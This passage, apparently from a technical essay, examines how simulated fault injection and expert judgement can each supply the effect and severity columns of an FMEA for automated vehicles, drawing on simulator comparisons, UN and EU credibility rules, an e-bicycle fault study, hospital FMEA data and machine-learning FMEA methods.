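Overall agreement between simulators is also weak evidence that they agree on failures. Most of the agreement between Sorokin and colleagues' simple and detailed simulators was on harmless runs, and just 1.7% of the 592 scenarios, about ten, failed in both. Only 6.5% of the simple simulator's failures for one driving system, and 9.3% for the other, also occurred in the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues state that the simple simulator missed failures more often than it produced false ones, but the rates they report imply the opposite.

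The choice of simulator mattered most when another car cut in. In six searches, the simple simulator ran 3,675 of these tests and found no failure that the detailed one confirmed. Searches that used only the detailed simulator averaged 129 failures in about 320 tests each. An engineer who relied on the simple simulator would have recorded "no effect" in a scenario where the detailed one produced many collisions and near misses. The study used the detailed simulator as its reference throughout, so it does not show how many of these failures a real car would have had.

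### What regulators ask of a simulator

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, accepts simulation results as evidence only if the manufacturer establishes that the simulation tools are credible. It names five properties to assess:

| Property | Question for a fault injection campaign |
|---|---|
| Capability | Can the tool represent a stuck steering motor or a late message at all? |
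| Accuracy | How closely do its results match measured data? |
| Correctness | Are the data and algorithms sound, with no fault leaking into the simulated world? |
| Usability | Do the people who run it have the training and procedures they need? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the roads, manoeuvres and faults in this FMEA? |

(The regulation supplies the properties. The questions in the right-hand column apply them to fault injection.)

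The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations has since adopted rules that cover many more countries, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria", according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads to demonstrate safety.

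The same rules exist in two legal forms. One falls under a 1958 agreement whose 62 member states accept vehicles approved in one another's countries. The other falls under a 1998 agreement that does not require this and includes the United States, Canada and China.

The rules do not seem to be in force yet. WAM expected them to take effect about a month after the vote, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official of the responsible UN working party told the news agency AFP he expected January 2027. The later date fits the procedure of the 1958 agreement better, because the UN first has to notify the member states, and the regulation does not bind those that object. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the working group also had a draft guidance document in May 2026 that gives explanations and examples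 but adds no new obligations.

Evidence that a simulator matches a fault-free vehicle does not automatically cover a faulty one. A manufacturer could compare simulated and real stops from a hundred speeds, find close agreement, and still not know how well the simulator represents a car with one locked wheel. If the FMEA relies on simulated faults, the evidence of credibility has to include some physical tests with the same faults.

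### Errors that change every rating and errors that change the order

An FMEA team uses severity ratings to decide what to work on first, so a simulator whose results are all somewhat wrong can still be useful if it puts the failure modes in the right order. That depends on whether its errors affect all the failure modes alike.

Take the frozen camera from the first section, with a car 20 metres ahead that brakes to a stop, and add the false braking with a car 15 metres behind. Assume that in reality the driver behind brakes after one second. The table gives the collision speeds and Sini's severity classes for a perfect simulator and for two flawed ones:

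| Failure mode | Perfect simulator | Faulty car's brakes 8% too weak | Traffic behind never reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera freezes for 1.6 s | 19 km/h, S0 | 23 km/h, S1 | 19 km/h, S0 |
| Camera freezes for 2 s | 35 km/h, S2 | 36 km/h, S3 | 35 km/h, S2 |
| False hard braking | No collision | No collision | 48 km/h, S3 |

A simulator with brakes that are too weak rates both camera faults one class higher but keeps the faults in the same order. A simulator with unresponsive traffic changes only one rating, but that change moves false braking from last place to first. Only the second simulator would direct the team to the wrong problem, though the two might seem about equally bad to an engineer who compared average collision speeds with reality.

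Errors in tyre grip, braking or mass tend to affect every run in which the vehicle brakes or turns hard. Errors in images, the behaviour of other people, timing or a particular fault model tend to affect the results for some faults and not others. The division isn't strict, because an error in tyre grip changes the result for a stuck steering motor far more than for a fault at walking pace.

Yuan and Kurdahi's generated tests kept the order of the bench results but not the exact values. For the model car's end-to-end network, simulation reversed the order. The real car drove the hard course without a failure but failed every time in the new room, while the simulated car did the opposite.

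Even if the simulator ranks the failure modes correctly, a uniform error of a few per cent can change a design decision, for example by moving a failure from S2 to S3, because fault-tolerant time intervals and integrity levels depend on the actual values. An engineer can check whether the order or only the values are wrong by injecting a few failure modes from the top, middle and bottom of the list into a real vehicle under safe conditions. If the order holds but the values differ, correcting the brakes or tyres in the simulator may be enough. If the order changes, the engineer has to find out which premise failed for the failure modes that moved.

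## Simulated effects compared with expert judgement

An imperfect simulator may still predict failure effects better than the engineers who would otherwise estimate them. The idea of using simulation this way is older than learned driving software. *Qualitative Order of Magnitude Energy-Flow-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2014) summarises a procedure published in 1998, in which a program simulates every component failure under the same operating conditions, compares the results with normal behaviour, and builds the FMEA from the differences. Siemens, which sells the simulation software Amesim, claims that engineers can use its results to fill in the effect column and the severity and detection ratings, and need separate statistics only for the occurrence rating.

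The claim that the effect column should be filled in from simulation results has three premises: experts misjudge effects or disagree about them, simulation corrects their errors, and the correction is worth the resources it requires.

### Thirteen faults in an electric bicycle

Few fault injection studies have anyone predict the effects beforehand. The finding that a gyroscope does more harm when it sends noise than when it sends nothing might have surprised a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) team, but nobody recorded a team's prediction.

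Bombarda and colleagues compared simulated fault effects with the predictions of the controller's designer for their electric bicycle, whose safety nobody had yet analysed. Two of the team listed 15 possible faults in the speed sensor, the controller's output and the sector sensor, which tells the controller which of six positions the motor is in. The designer, a co-author of the study, scored each fault for plausibility, frequency and criticality. The team dropped two faults that scored low on all three, and the designer then predicted the effect of each of the remaining 13.

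Eight predictions matched. These are the other five:

| Fault | Designer's prediction | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sector sensor | Extremely high currents, motor stops | Simulation aborts with an error |
| Sector sensor stuck at one value | Very high currents until the motor stops for good | Very high currents, speed oscillates, and the controller pushes hard to regain speed when the fault ends |
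| Noise on the controller's output | Currents oscillate significantly | Currents oscillate slightly |
| Controller's output amplified | Output reaches its limit, motor accelerates needlessly | Output oscillates, then returns to normal |
| Controller's output constant | Motor accelerates until it reaches equilibrium or the fault ends | Motor accelerates at full power, then loses power when the fault ends, so the speed swings widely |

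Not all five were dangers that the designer had overlooked. Noise on the controller's output had less effect than predicted. The aborted run exposed a bug in the simulation, whose model of the inverter (the circuit that feeds the motor) could not handle an invalid sector number, so that run gave no evidence against the designer's prediction.

The other three faults had side effects that the designer had not mentioned. In the most alarming case, the constant output, the bicycle reached about 40 km/h, although the legal limit for motor assistance is 25 km/h, and then slowed at about 2 m/s² without the rider braking. The designer had predicted the acceleration but not the sudden slowing. The trigger may explain part of the difference, because by default the tool ends a conditional fault as soon as its condition no longer holds. A fault that stayed on might have matched the prediction more closely.

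The study covered only 13 faults, so the true share of mismatches could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 68%. Nobody tested a real bicycle, so the results show how often one expert and one model disagreed, but not how often the expert was wrong.

The designer's answers are better evidence of misjudgement, because the designer gave the noisy sector sensor a criticality of 1 and the stuck one a 5 but later predicted very high currents and a stopped motor for both. An FMEA team that used those scores as severity ratings would have rated two nearly identical effects at opposite extremes.

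The bicycle's controller is a fixed formula. An expert who misses side effects of a formula will probably miss more in a trained network, but simulation also gets harder, because the simulator must supply a driving network with realistic images, while a motor controller needs only a few numbers. The result therefore doesn't show whether an engineer should trust the expert or the simulator about a learned system.

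### How much FMEA teams disagree

Some of the clearest measurements of disagreement come from hospitals, which use FMEA to examine how staff treat patients. At two hospitals in the same English health trust, separate teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 of the 83 different failures appeared on both lists. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the teams did not reach similar conclusions about the failures and their severity.

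Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the teams' work against three years of incident reports. The teams gave most of the reported failures a severity between 5 and 7, but the staff who reported them had rated the harm as none or minor. The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff expected most incidents to recur about once a year.

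The teams' severity ratings may still be right, because an FMEA team rates the worst credible outcome, whereas an incident report describes what happened to one patient. The comparison also includes only 13 incidents that matched a failure on the teams' lists, and staff don't report every mistake. But it does show a weakness in the ratings: they leave out less severe outcomes, as does a single "collision" entry for a frozen camera.

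Radiotherapy departments have measured how much individuals disagree when rating failure modes. For half of the 34 failure modes in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, at least one rating varied by more than 5 points between raters. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest risk priority number from any one person was 320, but the highest average was 207. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* found that physicists and radiation therapists gave significantly different risk priority numbers to 12% of the failure modes. All of these figures include occurrence or detection ratings, so they overstate how much a simulator of effects could reduce disagreement.

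Describing failure modes precisely can also reduce disagreement between experts, with less work than simulation. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* attributes much of the initial spread in scores to physicists understanding the failure modes differently. After the group rewrote them as concrete scenarios, the scores moved closer together. Fault injection requires the same precision, because a team cannot inject "camera image lost" without choosing between a black image and a frozen one. Part of the benefit of simulation may come from this step alone, which takes only a meeting. Before running any simulation, a manufacturer could test this by asking two teams to predict the same effects, once from vague FMEA rows and once from exact ones.

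### What the correction costs

Bombarda and colleagues estimate that they spent six months learning enough about the bicycle to design the 13 faults, or about two weeks per fault. Engineers who already know the product would need less time. Developing the original model had taken about 100 hours. Most of the work is preparation, so repeating the analysis takes less time, which favours simulation when the design changes often.

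Many rows of a failure analysis do not justify the work of preparing a simulation. Sini and colleagues consider manual classification effective where cause and effect are clear, as with an automatic parking brake or the mechanism that stops a closing window from trapping a hand. They recommend simulation where a failure interacts strongly with the movement of the whole vehicle. Their electric drive had 68 failure modes, but they injected only the open switch, because the circuit's symmetry let them apply the result to the other switches.

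A short calculation can also replace many runs. Krishnan (2021), in *An Integrated System Design and Safety Framework for Model-based Safety Assessment*, injected faults into a forward collision warning system in CARLA. The system warns the driver when the distance to the vehicle ahead falls below

warning distance (m) = 2.2 × closing speed (m/s) + 6.2

When a vehicle approaches a stationary car at 72 km/h (20 m/s), the warning comes at 50.2 metres, 2.5 seconds before impact. The US government's test for collision warnings requires at least 2.1 seconds, so an engineer can work out on paper that the system will fail if a fault delays the warning by more than about 0.4 seconds.

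Krishnan's simulation was useful because it covered many faults automatically, and few teams would work through 43 faults by hand again after every design change. In this scenario, 12 of the 43 injections violated at least one of the system's safety goals, including two that would still have passed the US test.

### What experts know that no simulator contains

In the hospital study, neither team listed the most commonly reported failure, staff forgetting to give a dose, which accounted for seven of the 22 incidents. A perfect simulator could have calculated the effects of all 83 listed failures without revealing this omission.

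Many causes also lie outside the simulated system. A workshop may replace a windscreen and skip the camera calibration, or a worker may tape over a robot's sensor because it stops the arm too often. A tester can easily rotate a simulated camera by one degree, but someone must first think of the skipped calibration. In the bicycle study, the new rows came from discussing the modelled faults, not from a simulated run. The discussion led the designer to think of faults that the design had never taken into account, such as battery degradation.

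Problems in the training data are even harder to find by simulation. A process FMEA, which manufacturers normally use for production lines, lists what can go wrong at each step of making a product. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, apply this method to developing a machine-learning model. They divide development into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and list failure modes, causes and good practice for each.

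Two examples show what a vehicle simulation would miss. If engineers take too long to collect data, the model may learn from the wrong season. If they validate it on data derived from the training set, it will seem more reliable than it is. A simulated car might drive well in both cases, especially if the simulated roads resemble the training data.

The ready-made template supplies the steps, failure modes, causes and good practice, but the team still has to judge the effect on the vehicle and the ratings. Some of the remedies are weak. The template lists automating the creation of input features as a remedy for wrongly scaled data, and documenting how engineers transformed the data as a remedy for poor features. Documentation helps trace such a mistake but would not prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues state that the method is not a stand-alone tool and still needed a worked demonstration.

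In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) report on applying ML FMEA to automated vehicles and humanoid robots. They added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. They also added a step for constructing the correct answers or reward signals the model learns from, and wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the usual ones were ambiguous when teams applied them to machine-learning development.

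Schmitt and colleagues call the method "proven", but none of the four contributions they list measures whether teams using it build safer models or agree more often. The method relies on the kind of judgement that varied so much in the hospitals, and the need for new criteria suggests that engineers also had trouble making such judgements.

Most of these objections concern the failure mode and cause columns. Someone who thinks of the skipped calibration may not be good at predicting how the car will drive afterwards. Engineers choose the scenarios and limits, which affects the effect column. But they write their choices down, so a colleague who disagrees with a limit of 0.8 metres can change it and run the simulation again, which isn't possible with an expert's intuition.

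### What the standards require

Simulation and expert analysis can therefore complement each other, and the standards for road vehicles allow both. ISO 26262 requires a table that gives the effect of each hardware failure mode and whether the car detects it, which manufacturers use to calculate whether the hardware is reliable enough. Sini and colleagues report that safety engineers usually classify the effects by hand. The standard also lists fault injection among its test methods, mainly to check that safety mechanisms work, and recommends it more strongly at higher integrity levels. So a manufacturer can let experts judge the effects and use fault injection only to test the safety mechanisms.

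Zeller argues in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* that engineers must also consider ISO 21448 for a system with learned components. Schmitt and colleagues report that the standard requires engineers to look for weaknesses in the specification of the machine learning and in its measurement data, and that an annex describes an analysis of the training process. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, requires analyses to ensure that developers follow good engineering practice throughout the pipeline.

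Schmitt and colleagues criticise these standards for requiring rigour without prescribing techniques, though they have an interest in this gap because they offer a method to fill it. The gap also matters to teams that use simulation, because none of the three standards has a rule for cases where a simulated effect contradicts an engineer's prediction.

### Dividing the work row by row

A team can decide for each row who should judge the effect. The rows below are illustrative:

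| Failure mode or problem | Who or what determines the effect | What else the row needs |
|---|---|---|
| Window motor turns too slowly | Engineer, by hand | Nothing from simulation |
| Collision warning comes late by a fixed time | Engineer, by calculation | A few runs to check the calculation |
| Camera freezes | Closed-loop simulation | A recording of a real freeze, and the supplier's failure rate |
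| Detector misses a pedestrian | Closed-loop simulation | Miss rate of the real detector |
| Robot arm presses too hard after losing its camera | Simulation, then tests on a real arm | A force limit from the engineer |
| Workshop skips the camera calibration | Simulation with a rotated camera | Service staff who know that this happens, and how often |
| Training data contain no winter roads | Review of the development pipeline | Tests of the detector on snow |

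The last row connects the two kinds of analysis. In the pipeline's FMEA, the effect of the missing data is that the detector overlooks more pedestrians in snow. The missing data then become a cause of the failure mode "misses a pedestrian" in the vehicle's FMEA, and simulation can show what the car does after the miss.

For any row that needs simulation, the engineer should write down a prediction before the first run, as the bicycle's designer did. This takes a few minutes and prevents people from believing afterwards that they had expected the result. If the prediction and the run agree, the row needs little further work unless both could share the same error, for instance because the same engineer made the prediction and built the model.

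If a simulated effect and an expert's judgement disagree, the engineer should look for the reason before choosing between them. An expert has good grounds to overrule a run if it aborted, produced impossible movements, used a fault unlike those that real parts produce, or put the vehicle in conditions for which nobody has validated the simulator. A surprising result is not enough reason on its own, because experts who overrule every result that surprises them can't use the simulation to find their own mistakes.

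The team should also ask for more evidence to lower a severity rating than to raise one. An engineer who knows of a real crash can raise a rating whatever the simulator produced, but lowering one should require a physical test or a demonstrated error in the model. Sini lowered an integrity level from D to B without either.

Krishnan's framework shows one way to record both simulated effects and expert judgement. It generates the FMEA as a spreadsheet in which an engineer can change any cell, and a program copies the changes back into the design model. Fault injection results go into a separate column. In the case study, the engineer removed a safety goal from the list of goals that an intermittent loss of the car's position would violate. Keeping the simulated results and the engineer's judgement in separate fields prevents either from overwriting the other.

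A complete record also needs the reason for the decision and a way to settle the disagreement. Here is how it might look for the bicycle's noisy sector sensor. The first four entries come from the study and the others are illustrative:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Noisy sector sensor |
| Prediction before the run | Extremely high currents, motor stops |
| Simulated effect | Run aborts because the sector number is 0 |
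| Reason for the difference | Inverter model cannot handle invalid values |
| Effect used for now | The designer's prediction, marked as provisional |
| How to settle it | Correct the inverter model, repeat the run, and test a motor on a bench |
| Versions | Controller and simulation model used for the run |

If the corrected model and the bench test contradict the designer, the team replaces the provisional effect with the new one but keeps the old prediction in the record. After a few hundred rows, the team can see which kinds of effects its engineers predict correctly and stop simulating those.
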